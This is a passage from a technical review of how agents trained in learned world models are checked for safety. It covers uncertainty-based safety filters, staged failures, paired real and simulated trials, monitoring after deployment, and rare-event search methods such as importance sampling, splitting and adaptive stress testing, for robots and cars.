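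| Cost model generalizes to it | 90% | 30% | 33% |

These rates are invented, but they show why good labels are weak evidence that the system is safe. Perfect labelers would add less than two percentage points. Better queries would add the most, but even perfect queries could not reveal the 30% of hazards that the world model can't show.

Multiplying the four rates is valid only because each rate applies to the hazards that passed the earlier stages. A designer who measured the rates on different sets of hazards could get the wrong total, for example because hazards that a world model draws badly are probably also harder for people to recognize.

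Catching 30% of hazards could also prevent more or less than 30% of accidents. It could prevent more if the system catches the most common hazards, or if the agent rarely goes near the others. It could prevent less because a planner uses the world model again after deployment. Even if a cost model has learned that sliding onto the grass is dangerous, it can't steer the planner away from a slide that the world model doesn't predict.

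### When safe recordings are enough

In an experiment by Rahtz and colleagues, removing real accidents from the world model's training data did not significantly change the agent's safety, either in the arenas with an edge or in those with blocks. Their main world models had learned from some unsafe recordings because the contractors made mistakes. For comparison, the researchers removed every recording that contained an unsafe state and retrained the world model. They then generated new clips, had contractors draw new reward curves, and trained new reward models on those curves.

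This is probably because both dangers were visible before anything went wrong. The reward curves already penalized getting close, so a clip didn't have to show a fall to teach the agent to stay away. An agent that avoids the last few steps before the edge also doesn't need an accurate prediction of what happens beyond it. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend a similar approach for catastrophes. If a car might drive off a cliff, they would count positions close to the cliff as unsafe, because people can record those under controlled conditions.

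The experiment removed the falls from the recordings but left the edge in. Because the contractors explored thoroughly, even the safe recordings should have shown the edge many times. A designer whose recordings contain no wet roads or no pedestrians therefore can't rely on this result.

Rahtz and colleagues describe a case with no such warning, in which a robot grips a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. Almost as soon as the gripper opens, the cup can't be saved, so labelers have no stretch of near-unsafe states to mark. A designer could ask them to mark any position high above the floor as unsafe, but the robot would then avoid putting cups on a high shelf.

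Rahtz and colleagues offer two partial answers. One is to train the world model on plastic cups and hope that it generalizes to porcelain. The other is that the agent may never need to learn about drops, because it stays close to the behavior that people rewarded, which is carrying the cup with the gripper closed. They add that the second answer fails when the danger lies on the way to the goal, as the blocks did on the way to the apples.

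Later tests of robot world models suggest that the cup is an even harder case. Duan and colleagues found that picking fruit was the weakest task for the best model and for others, which suggests that small objects remain difficult. A cup slipping out of the gripper may give no early warning, and the world model may also show the cup staying where it is. In addition to safe recordings, SafeDojo's training data included 750 collisions from a simulator for each group of tasks.

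### Poor world models and changed colors

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested how bad a world model can get before DROPJ stops working. They trained new models on 25 and on 10 recordings of Car Racing instead of 600, then repeated the driving and labeling inside each one.

The world model trained on 25 recordings could barely generate bends. Cars trained with it earned less reward and spent more time on the grass, but they still drove well, even around bends. The car trained with safety reasons got only slightly worse, while the one trained on ordinary preferences declined more. With 10 recordings, the world model was too poor for planning, and neither car managed more than trivial driving.

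Grass is an easy hazard for a weak model to depict. It lies beside every stretch of road, stays still and has its own color, so labelers could judge whether a car was on it even when the model had trouble with bends. When the researchers made similar cuts to the number of recordings in the version with potholes and other cars, they found that it normally needed more. The success with 25 recordings shows that DROPJ can work with a poor picture of the road when the danger remains visible. A world model that draws bends accurately but leaves out potholes could be much more dangerous.

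Kazantzidis and colleagues also changed the game after training. Their cars could still drive the track in the opposite direction, and a wider road made little difference. When the road was narrower, the car trained on ordinary preferences could not stay on it unless the researchers adjusted its planner. The car trained with safety reasons tried to stay on even where it barely fit. It usually tried to stay on at very sharp bends too, even if it had to stop.

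Changing the color of either the grass or the road left the cars competitive, but changing both, as snow can do overnight on a real road, made them much worse. Kazantzidis and colleagues think this is because the reward model had learned to associate gray with road and green with grass. This could have happened even if every label was correct. No clip showed green road or gray grass, so the labels fit "stay off the grass" and "stay off green things" equally well.

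## How can hazards the model leaves out be caught before deployment?

If no clip shows a hazard, information about it has to come from outside the clips. A designer can look for situations where the model's predictions are unreliable, record low-stakes versions of real failures, check imagined runs against real ones, or let the agent act under supervision while people keep labeling its behavior.

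### Treating uncertainty as danger

The remedy that takes the least effort is to train an ensemble of networks to predict what will happen next, and have the agent avoid any state where their predictions differ a lot. This requires no labels for the missing hazard. ReQueST instead uses disagreement to choose questions for people.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a system of this kind called UNISafe. They illustrate the problem with a simulated car whose world model had no recordings of one dangerous area. When the imagined car drove into that area, the next frames showed it in a safe place somewhere else. UNISafe guards against this in five steps:

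1. Train an ensemble of networks on the same recordings as the world model. Each takes a compressed state and an action, and outputs a probability distribution over the next state.
2. Measure how far these distributions differ at each imagined step. The measure subtracts the randomness that the networks themselves predict, so an event that is merely hard to foresee, such as a bounce, doesn't count as missing knowledge.
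3. Set a threshold, and count any step above it as a failure, along with the states that a classifier trained on failure labels calls unsafe.
4. Inside the world model, learn a safety value for each state, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as it can.
5. At deployment, predict where the robot's next action leads. If the safety value there is too low, a backup policy takes over.

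The designer sets the threshold using conformal calibration, a statistical method for limiting false alarms. Suppose the designer keeps 99 recordings out of training. Each recording's score is the level that nearly all of its uncertainty readings stay below. The designer sorts the scores and takes the 95th smallest as the threshold. If a new recording comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among the others, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. The calibration doesn't measure how many hazards the system misses, because all 99 recordings come from conditions the model already covers.

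Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the safety filter used | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Failure labels | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| Uncertainty, with training on successes only | 28% | 71% | 1% |
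| Failure labels and uncertainty | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Failure labels and a cruder measure of uncertainty | 18% | 54% | 28% |

Labels and uncertainty seem to catch partly different failures, since the two together did better than either alone. The cruder measure in the last row doesn't separate missing knowledge from ordinary randomness. It prevented slightly more failures, but the robot often made no progress.

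The choice of threshold also matters. In a simpler test, none of the car's 1,000 recordings showed it entering the dangerous zone, yet UNISafe still identified 95% of the unsafe states. When Seo and colleagues raised the calibrated threshold by 0.3, that fell to 43%. The test favored UNISafe because almost every unfamiliar state was also dangerous.

### When all the models make the same mistake

Networks trained on the same recordings can agree and all be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested a simulated car on a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as usual. The 1,500 training recordings contained no such patch, so all the networks had learned the normal speed and agreed on it. UNISafe's disagreement score therefore barely changed when the car entered the patch, and the car hit an obstacle. Networks could make the same mistake on a wet bend that looks like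 a dry one.

Using more networks doesn't solve this if they all learn from the same data. Wang and colleagues warn of common-mode failure, in which parts of a system that share data or internal representations fail together. They add that a model used to evaluate an agent provides good evidence only if it is sufficiently independent of that agent.

Disagreement can also fade during a clip. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained a widely used type of world model on four simulated movement tasks. They generated 50-step rollouts and carried out the same actions in the original simulator. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high but soon dropped to the level of familiar rollouts, even though the predicted body positions kept drifting from the true ones. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the world model pulling its rollouts back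 toward states that its training data covers well. The model also overestimated rewards.

On a wet road, this could look like a skid that turns into ordinary driving after a few frames. A designer should therefore judge a clip by its highest disagreement, not its average. That would still miss the rollouts that began in familiar states, where disagreement stayed low throughout while the error grew.

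Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, are more optimistic. They tested three warning signals on about 9,000 short clips from 200 simulated tasks, and each correlated at about 0.80 with the actual prediction error. One signal turns a predicted state into an image, compresses the image again and checks whether the same state comes back. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a signal can be good at ranking clips by error and still miss a wrong prediction that looks familiar. The clips also came from tasks the model had trained on, so the results are weaker evidence about new conditions.

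### Staging failures that do little harm

Adding real data, either from past accidents or from the staged failures that Kazantzidis and colleagues suggested, with foam barriers and plastic cups, fixes the cause of the agreement. A staged failure is most useful if everything leading up to the harm is real and only whatever would be harmed is replaced. A car braking in front of foam has its real weight, tires and stopping distance. A plastic cup is a weaker substitute because it is lighter than porcelain and may slip at a different grip force, although adding weight to it would help. The recordings don't have to show the real damage, because the world model needs to learn that the cup falls, and the labelers can be told to treat it as porcelain.

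Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for staging with CureWM, a method described in *World Models Dream of Success*. They start from a successful run and change the robot's actions from a chosen point on, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. They vary the size of the change, carry out each version and record whether it really fails. They then further train an existing world model on both the failures and the altered runs that still succeeded.

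On a real robot arm that moved a cup, 40 demonstrations yielded 140 altered runs, of which 107 failed. Three volunteers later watched videos generated by the world model for 15 other action sequences that had failed in reality. A majority judged 8 of the 15 videos to show success before the additional training and none after it. For five sequences that had succeeded in reality, the number judged successful rose from three to five, so the model had not simply learned to predict failure every time. The test was small, but it directly measured how often the model's videos would mislead a labeler.

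In a larger simulated test, the improvement came with more false alarms. The share of failing actions for which the model predicted success fell from 80% to 30%, but the share of successful actions for which it predicted failure rose from 31% to 38%. A cost model trained on such predictions would be safer but somewhat more likely to penalize actions that would have succeeded.

Staged failures may also teach a model more than old accident records do. Xu and colleagues compared 140 staged failures with 140 failures that a robot's policy had produced on its own in simulation. After training on the staged failures, the model's scores for successful and failing actions were 0.124 apart on average, compared with 0.014 after training on the policy's own failures. A staged failure begins exactly like a successful run, so the model can learn which change in the action caused the failure. Xu and colleagues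 caution that the two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures.

The benefit may not carry over from one object to another. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on failures with the cup and then adapted it to picking up a cube, the cup failures did not improve its predictions of failures with the cube, though staged failures with the cube did. This makes it less likely that a robot can learn about porcelain from plastic, at least if the two behave differently in the gripper.

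When conditions change, a modest number of new recordings may be enough to adapt a world model. Hansen and Wang adapted theirs to ten unfamiliar simulated tasks with 50 recordings of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that planned with the model scored 0.276 without new recordings, 0.228 with recordings of random actions, and 0.362 with recordings of people playing.

They also tried an automatic collector that took the actions with the strongest warning signal. It reached 0.325 without any human skill, but on a real road it would send the car into the situations where the model is least reliable. After a snowfall, having a person drive the new runs would be safer.

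### Correcting imagined failure rates with paired trials

A designer can also measure how much the imagined runs understate the danger. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. Here it takes the failure rate from a large number of imagined runs and corrects it using trials carried out both in the model and in reality:

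corrected rate = imagined failure rate + (real failures − imagined failures) / number of pairs

Suppose the car leaves the road in 4% of 10,000 imagined runs. The designer draws another 100 starting situations at random and runs each one twice, once in the world model and once on a real track. The real car leaves the road in 9 situations and the imagined car in 5, including 3 where both do. The corrected rate is 4% + (9 − 5)/100 = 8%.

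The margin of error comes from scoring each pair +1 if only the real car failed, −1 if only the imagined car did, and 0 otherwise. Six pairs score +1, two score −1 and 92 score 0. The scores have a mean of 0.04 and a variance of 8/100 − 0.04² = 0.0784, so the standard error of the mean is the square root of 0.0784/100, or 2.8 percentage points. The 10,000 imagined runs have a standard error of only 0.2 points, so combining the two still gives about 2.8. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 5.5 points.

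Almost all of this margin comes from the paired trials, so a million more imagined runs would hardly reduce it. The imagined runs add very little, since the 100 real trials alone would give 9%, plus or minus 5.6 points. The model helps so little because it often fails in different situations from the real car. If all five imagined failures had coincided with real ones, the margin would have been 3.9 points, which would take about 210 real trials without the model.

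Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to robots in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They had a real arm pick up toy kitchen items and rebuilt each scene in a physics simulator. With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials and several hundred extra simulated trials, they needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials for the same precision when real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.72. In another setup, the correlation was close to zero and the simulator did not reduce the number of real trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same correction for fine manipulation tasks. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that when real data is scarce, the benefit of simulation does not grow in proportion to the amount of simulated data.

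A related method, control variates, gives the model less weight when the model matches reality poorly. In the car example, the best weight is about 0.54, which gives a rate of 8.5% with a margin of 5.1 points. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) uses the method during training, so that a biased simulator can help improve a policy in the real world. Using control variates for safety claims needs care, because the weight must be estimated from the same few pairs. In a test by Badithela and colleagues, the control-variate intervals seemed to miss the true value more often as the number of simulated trials grew.

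Simple margins of error are also misleading when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 imagined runs fail and none of the 100 pairs contains a real or imagined failure. The formula gives a failure rate of 0.1%, plus or minus 0.06 percentage points. But 100 real trials without a failure can only rule out failure rates above about 3%. Badithela and colleagues avoid this problem by using intervals that remain valid for small samples.

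The real trial in each pair must be safe to run. A designer can run it on a closed track, at low speed, with foam obstacles and a person at the brake. However, the correction assumes that the pairs are a random sample of the situations in the imagined runs. If the designer leaves out the situations that are too dangerous to try, where an error would do the most harm, the corrected rate doesn't apply to them.

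### Continuing to label after deployment

Kazantzidis and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained safely in imagination can still enter unsafe states once deployed if its reward model lacks some safety requirement. The last remedy is therefore to limit what the agent may do at first. A car might begin on quiet, dry roads at low speed, with a person ready to take over. People can label the recording of each takeover, and the world model can train on it. The designer widens the permitted conditions as takeovers become rare.

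This again requires constant supervision, but software can reduce the burden by comparing each prediction with what happens next. Cao and Bansal use this comparison instead of disagreement. At each step, their system measures the distance between the state the world model predicted and the state inferred from the new camera image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction. It then assumes the worst state within that radius, and a backup policy takes over if that state is too close to failure.

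The radius adapts as the robot moves. In the experiments, the target was for 20% of errors to fall outside it. After each error outside the radius, the system lowered the tolerated error rate by 0.04, which enlarged the radius. After each error inside the radius, it raised the rate by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one error in five falls outside, which keeps the long-run share near 20%. An upper limit on the radius keeps the robot from guarding against states that could never occur.

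On the slippery patch, the error rose sharply as soon as the car sped up, and the backup policy steered it away in time. Cao and Bansal also tested a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can, using 480 replayed runs across four methods. When the camera images arrived late, their method prevented twice as many failures as the best competing method. But it can react only after a prediction has gone wrong in reality, which may be soon enough when a car starts to slide but is too late once a gripper has dropped a porcelain cup.

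The same comparison can select recordings for labelers. *MEND* (2026) describes a system that logs suspicious predictions so that the world model can learn from them later. If an alarm goes off in at most 5% of normal runs, a fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day would produce up to 50 false alarms to review, which is far less work than watching every run. People should still check a random sample of the other runs, because the alarm detects unexpected outcomes, whether or not they are harmful. A world model might correctly predict that a car will pass very close to a cyclist, and then no alarm would go off.

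The false-alarm limit depends on stable conditions. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets its alarm threshold from normal runs alone and warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors or a different operator can invalidate it, so long deployments may need new thresholds. *Foresight* (2026), another failure detector for robots, also depends on stable conditions, and its world model may be too slow for tasks that need quick reactions. If some of the "normal" runs used for recalibration contain small, unnoticed skids, the threshold rises and similar skids stop triggering the alarm. Someone should review the runs before they go into the calibration set.

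### Hazards nobody has thought of

People can't stage a hazard nobody has thought of, but staging other hazards may still help a model recognize it. In simulation, Xu and colleagues left one type of failure out of the training data and tested the model on it. When they left out weak grips, the model scored 20 of 56 weak-grip failures as successes in one training run and 16 in another, down from 40. When they left out tilted wrists, the number rose from 39 of 57 to 41. Records of past accidents are a better source of unforeseen hazards, since some of those accidents surprised the people involved.

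Disagreement among models can flag a hazard that no one foresaw, provided that the situation looks unlike the models' training data. It detected the zone that UNISafe's car had never entered but missed the slippery patch.

Paired trials and supervised deployment can expose any hazard that occurs during them. People have to judge the real runs, because a cost model that has never learned about a hazard may label it as safe. The main limit is the number of runs. A hazard that appears in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 paired trials, but one that appears in 0.1% has only a 10% chance. If a hazard appears once in 10,000 runs, people need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Few designers could run that many paired trials, so people will probably first see such a hazard in a deployed agent.

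## How are rare dangerous states brought before labelers?

If a hazard appears in a fraction p of random rollouts, the chance of not seeing it in n rollouts is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because ln 20 is about 3. For a 1-in-10,000 hazard, that is the 30,000 rollouts mentioned earlier. The robot videos that people scored in Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) last 8 seconds each. At that length, someone would have to watch for about 67 hours to have a 95% chance of seeing the hazard at least once.

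A cost model would not learn much from one sighting. Saunders and colleagues estimated that their Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples for Pong. Collecting 120 examples of this hazard would take about 1.2 million rollouts and 2,700 hours of watching, more than a working year.

Some hazards are far rarer than that. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car with noisy sensors meeting one other vehicle at an intersection. When the other vehicle approached on the same road as the car, 707.2 million random runs produced 1,028 collisions, about 1.5 per million. Searching that many runs was feasible because a program can tell when two vehicles touch. If only a person could recognize the danger, someone would have to watch about two million clips to be reasonably sure of seeing it once. Generating rollouts takes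 little effort compared with watching them, so the useful way to reduce the work is to show people a larger share of dangerous ones.

### Importance sampling

Random rollouts follow the probabilities built into the simulator, such as how often it rains and how large the sensor errors are. Importance sampling changes these probabilities so that dangerous rollouts come up more often, then corrects for the change when estimating how common the danger really is. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, give the estimate as

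(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here p(x) is the natural probability of a rollout x, q(x) is its probability under the altered settings, and f(x) is 1 if the rollout is dangerous and 0 if it isn't. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the rollout's weight.

Suppose the sampler makes roads wetter and bends sharper until the 1-in-10,000 hazard appears in 10% of rollouts. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once then takes about 30 rollouts, or four minutes instead of 67 hours. Dangerous rollouts have an average weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. If 3 of the 30 rollouts are dangerous and have this average weight, the estimated rate is 3 × 0.001/30 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate.

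The ideal q draws only dangerous rollouts, in the proportions in which they naturally occur. Every weight would then equal the hazard's true probability, so a single rollout would give that probability exactly. But building this sampler requires already knowing which rollouts are dangerous.

A poor choice of q can hide a hazard. Suppose half of the skids happen on wet leaves and half on ice, and the sampler adds warm rain. Skids on leaves rise to 10% of rollouts, while skids on ice fall from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200,000. A batch of 1,000 rollouts would then have only a 0.5% chance of including a skid on ice. The estimated skid rate would almost always be about half the true rate, and the labelers would see no skids on ice.

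### Splitting

Splitting leaves the natural probabilities alone and restarts rollouts from the most dangerous states reached so far. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes the requirements: a score that rises as a rollout approaches the danger, a series of thresholds, and a simulator that can save its state and resume from it. For a car that might leave the road, the score could be its closeness to the edge:

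1. Run 100 rollouts, and save the simulator's state whenever the car comes within a meter of the edge.
2. Start 100 new rollouts from the saved states, with fresh random events, and save the states in which the car comes within 50 centimeters.
3. Start another 100 from those, and save the states within 20 centimeters.
4. Start the last 100 from there, and count how many end on the grass.

If a tenth of the rollouts pass each of the four stages, the probability of leaving the road is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. The computer runs 400 partial rollouts, and about 10 of them leave the road. Random sampling would need 100,000 rollouts to produce as many. Labelers need to watch only the final 100, which takes about 13 minutes.

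A world model suits this procedure because a program can easily copy its compressed state and memory. But rollouts that start from the same saved state share the same past, so all 10 accidents may come from a single approach to a single bend, and labelers would then see the same hazard ten times. The procedure also requires the score to rise before the harm occurs. When a gripper drops a porcelain cup, there may be no intermediate state to save.

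The program can set the thresholds as it runs, so the designer doesn't have to guess them. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), which applies the method to rare events in finance, bases them on the scores the rollouts have reached.

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) uses a similar idea to save computation with language-model agents, branching a simulated customer's conversation partway through instead of starting again. On airline tasks, one conversation per task with a budget of two branches exposed failures on 40 tasks using 473,000 tokens, while five complete conversations per task exposed failures on the same number using 903,000.

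### Adaptive stress testing

Almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves into it at the last moment. A clip of that crash says little about the car, so it makes sense to look for the likeliest way to fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained an adversary to do this. The adversary is a second agent that controls disturbances in the simulator, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles. It receives

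- a bonus if the rollout ends in failure,
- a penalty of −d if it doesn't, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how far the system was from failing,
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus for failure is large enough, the most probable path to failure has the highest total. Suppose a car crashes after three gusts that each have a probability of 0.1, or after one swerve with a probability of 0.00001. The logarithms total −6.9 for the gusts and −11.5 for the swerve, so the adversary learns to use the gusts.

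Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They defined a failure as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In some of the three-aircraft cases, all the pilots received the same instruction and the aircraft never separated. The developers already knew of this rare fault and were working on it. Other failures involved maneuvers so violent that pilots would hardly ever fly them. The most likely path is therefore only as realistic as the probabilities assigned to the disturbances.

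In the remaining encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a failure was impossible or the search had missed it. Searches of this kind, including adaptive stress testing, also tend to converge on a single failure, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) similarly describes common failure searches as covering a limited part of the failure space. Limited coverage may be enough for an engineer who wants to fix the worst fault, but a cost model needs labeled examples of many kinds of danger. It helps to start the search from many different situations, as Lee and colleagues did.

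### Searching for a danger nobody has labeled

These methods need a danger score before anyone has labeled a clip. According to Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, optimization searches use a cost function that measures how safe a rollout is. For the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X, this can be the distance between two aircraft. No one has a formula for a risky overtake, which is why people have to label the clips. The method is therefore circular, because the search needs a score to find clips worth labeling, and the score is supposed to be learned from those labels.

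If no miss distance is available, Lee and colleagues suggest giving every rollout that doesn't fail the same large penalty. The adversary then gets no credit for a near miss. A program still has to recognize the failure.

One approach is to start with a rough model of which states are dangerous and improve it in rounds, as ReQueST does when it searches for the lowest predicted reward. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) refines a rough failure model using a mix of unexplored cases, cases near the predicted boundary of failure, and cases where the model predicts failure. This is safer than requesting only predicted failures, which would mostly confirm what the model has already learned.

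Searching for dangerous states in repeated rounds can be extremely effective when the score used to rank them is good. Wang and colleagues trained a generator of sensor errors on the tenth of runs in which the vehicles came closest, had it produce new errors, and repeated the process. In the scenario with 1.5 collisions per million random runs, 21% of the final generator's samples caused a collision, an increase of about 150,000 times. But from the start, the researchers had an exact measure of distance. A cost model trained on a few labels would give the search much less information.

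Common failures can also crowd out rarer ones between rounds. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) first trained one generator for vehicles approaching an intersection from all four directions. Collisions with vehicles from the north dominated the training data, and the generator missed the other directions. Training a separate generator for each direction solved this, but a designer can do that only for known categories of danger.

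Searching for novelty requires no danger score, but it wastes many labels on harmless clips. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this tradeoff in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, using a task in which a car's vision system has to detect other vehicles. With novelty alone, only 11% of the selected scenes were failures, but those failures were the most varied, with a variety score of 0.91. Without the parts of the method that promote variety, 32% of the scenes were failures, but the score fell to 0.48. The complete method reached 24% and 0.78. For a first cost model, the varied failures are probably worth labeling the extra harmless clips.

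People can also supply dangerous states directly. In DROPJ, a person drives into danger inside the world model, so no program needs a definition of danger in advance. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) uses critical states supplied by experts to guide the search in adaptive stress testing. But drivers and experts will cover only the dangers they think of.

Accident records can supply hazards that nobody foresaw, but Wang and colleagues note that large numbers of real failure records may be hard to collect for new driving systems. Language models can write hazardous scenarios in any quantity, but they learn from what people have written, so they may well miss the same hazards as the experts. Google DeepMind used a language model to filter scenarios for a robot, discarding any whose danger was clear from the instruction alone, before editing the hazards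 into images.

A sensible plan is to start with accident records and deliberate driving, train a cost model on those labels, and then search in rounds. Each round should include some random and some novel clips.

### Correcting for too many dangerous clips

If 10% of the labeled clips are dangerous but only 0.01% of ordinary rollouts are, the cost model learns that danger is far more common than it is. This has little effect when a car is plainly on the grass, but a large effect when a blurred shape in fog may be a pedestrian or a shadow, because the model can estimate the danger only from how often similar shapes were dangerous in the labeled clips.

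The correction uses odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (natural odds of danger / odds of danger in the labeled clips)

In the example, the natural odds are 0.0001/0.9999 and the odds in the labeled clips are 0.1/0.9, so the correction multiplies the predicted odds by about 0.0009.

| Predicted probability of danger | Corrected probability |
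|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09% |
| 90% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 99.99% | 90% |

The car may still need to stop for the shape when the corrected probability is small. If hitting a pedestrian is 10,000 times as bad as stopping for nothing, driving on with a 0.09% chance of hitting one is, on average, nine times as bad as stopping. If the only possible obstacle is a cardboard box, and hitting it is ten times as bad as stopping, the car should drive on. With the uncorrected 50%, it would stop for the box too. Keeping the distortion as a safety margin is a poor idea because it adds the same caution for boxes as for people.

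The formula assumes that the dangerous clips are typical of dangerous rollouts and the safe clips typical of safe ones. A search that favors spectacular crashes or narrow escapes violates this assumption. With importance sampling, a designer can instead weight each clip by p(x)/q(x) during training. But among the 30 clips in the earlier example, the three dangerous ones have a combined weight of 0.003 and the 27 safe ones about 30. A network could get all three dangerous clips wrong and hardly increase its training error. It is probably better to train without the weights and use them afterward, on a separate set of clips, to adjust the predicted probabilities.

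ReQueST's optimized clips have no such weight, because an optimizer constructs them instead of drawing them with a known probability, so the designer needs a separate sample to correct the cost model. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trained a model on extra failures, but used its scores only to rank situations by danger. Ranking is enough for choosing what to show people, but a planner that weighs danger against progress needs probabilities.

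Too many dangerous clips can also make the labeling method of Chirra and colleagues fail, because it treats a state as unsafe if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Open road appears in nearly every segment, so if 60% of the segments are unsafe, it occurs more often in unsafe ones, and the classifier would learn to label it unsafe.

### Finding different hazards on a fixed budget

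Recent studies have measured how many failures a search can find when it can check only a few cases. In each study, a program checked the cases, so the results measure how well the searches work but not how many clips people would label correctly.

Xu and colleagues trained a world model on the log of an agent's training, including its failures. Given a new situation, such as a parking lot or a road, their system generates several imagined attempts by the agent and calculates a failure score. A search then selects 50 situations, and the original simulator runs each one. A person could watch 50 clips of 8 seconds in under seven minutes. The table shows the average number of failures that were not already in the log.

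| Task | World model | Best other prediction model | Random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 14.5 | 11.2 | Under 1 |
| Keeping a humanoid robot upright | 21.5 | 17.6 | At most 4 |
| Driving on generated roads | 12.2 | 6.8 | Under 1 |

The lead over the best other model was statistically significant for parking and driving but not for the humanoid. These hazards were also fairly easy to find, since random tests found a parking failure about once in 100 tries and the logs already contained between 132 and 836 failures per task. The experiment shows that a search can build on known failures, which is easier than finding the first example of a 1-in-10,000 hazard.

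The total number of failures a search finds can be misleading, because many may be copies of known ones. On the driving task, one search started from recorded failures and repeatedly made small changes to them. On average, 36.8 of its 50 roads caused a failure, but 33.0 of those were exact copies of failures in the log. The 3.8 new ones covered an average of only 1.1 groups of similar behavior. Ranking 3,000 fresh roads by their failure score and testing the top 50 produced 12.2 new failures in 4.8 groups. Xu and colleagues suggest that the search stayed near known roads because the world model predicted the danger around them so precisely. Less accurate models sometimes did better with this search because their errors led it elsewhere.

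Some cars in the world model also kept driving past the point where they crashed in the simulator, but the model still ranked the roads well. A model that is too inaccurate for labeling can therefore still be useful for choosing clips, provided that a better simulator produces the version people see. *SimFusion* (2026) also uses predictions that take little compute to reduce the number of runs in an accurate driving simulator. It took an average of 62 seconds per confirmed failure, including the time spent preparing its predictor, compared with 99 seconds for an existing method. In most cases, it also found more varied failures than the methods it was compared with.

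Parashar and colleagues used simulation to choose commands that a real four-legged robot might fail to follow, and tested the robot in at most 30 trials. About 60% of the trials that counted toward the result were failures, compared with 50% for an earlier method. The difference was larger for severe failures, at 20% compared with zero for the earlier method. The researchers repeated the experiment only twice, so the percentages are rough.

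Varying the starting conditions also helps find failures. *Dynasto* (2026) found about 22% more groups of failures in simulated driving when it searched over starting conditions as well as another vehicle's behavior. Selecting starting conditions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates, found slightly more groups than choosing them at random, but the difference was not statistically significant. A designer could reasonably try random starts first.

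Wang and colleagues checked how much their generator missed, using more than 1,000 randomly found collisions for each direction. By their measure, the generator covered 80% of the variety in the scenario where 21% of its samples collided, but only 43% for vehicles from the west. For vehicles from the north, a simpler method produced collisions in 1.3% of samples, compared with 0.5% for the generator, but covered only 48% of the variety, compared with the generator's 90%. Choosing between the two by collision rate alone would therefore show labelers fewer kinds of collision.

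### Hazards that no search can reach

A search can find only states that the model can produce. Importance sampling can make a hazard a thousand times as common, but only if the model gives it a nonzero probability. Splitting can repeatedly bring an imagined car to the edge of the road, but if the model never lets a car slide, no rollout will show it sliding off.

A model can also miss a hazard in one situation but produce it in others. Parashar and colleagues found scenes in which a robot picked up a can in the simulator that guided the search but failed in the simulator that stood in for the real system. A search that used only the first simulator would have rejected those scenes as safe. In a world model that has learned only from dry roads, p is zero for a skid on ice, so 3/p is undefined and no number of rollouts would be enough.

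## Can generated video stand in for trials on real robots and vehicles?

Most of the experiments with human labelers used a video game as the "real" environment. Google DeepMind compared generated video with more than 1,600 trials on physical robots. The video predicted fairly well which robot policies would do better. It also showed unsafe behavior that the real robot then repeated, but the study doesn't report how often the video missed a danger.

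### Running a robot policy inside Veo

The study used Veo 2, a general text-to-video model. Google DeepMind trained it further on recordings of robots doing many kinds of tasks. The resulting model takes a camera image and a sequence of future robot poses, and predicts the images the cameras would record as the robot moves through those poses.

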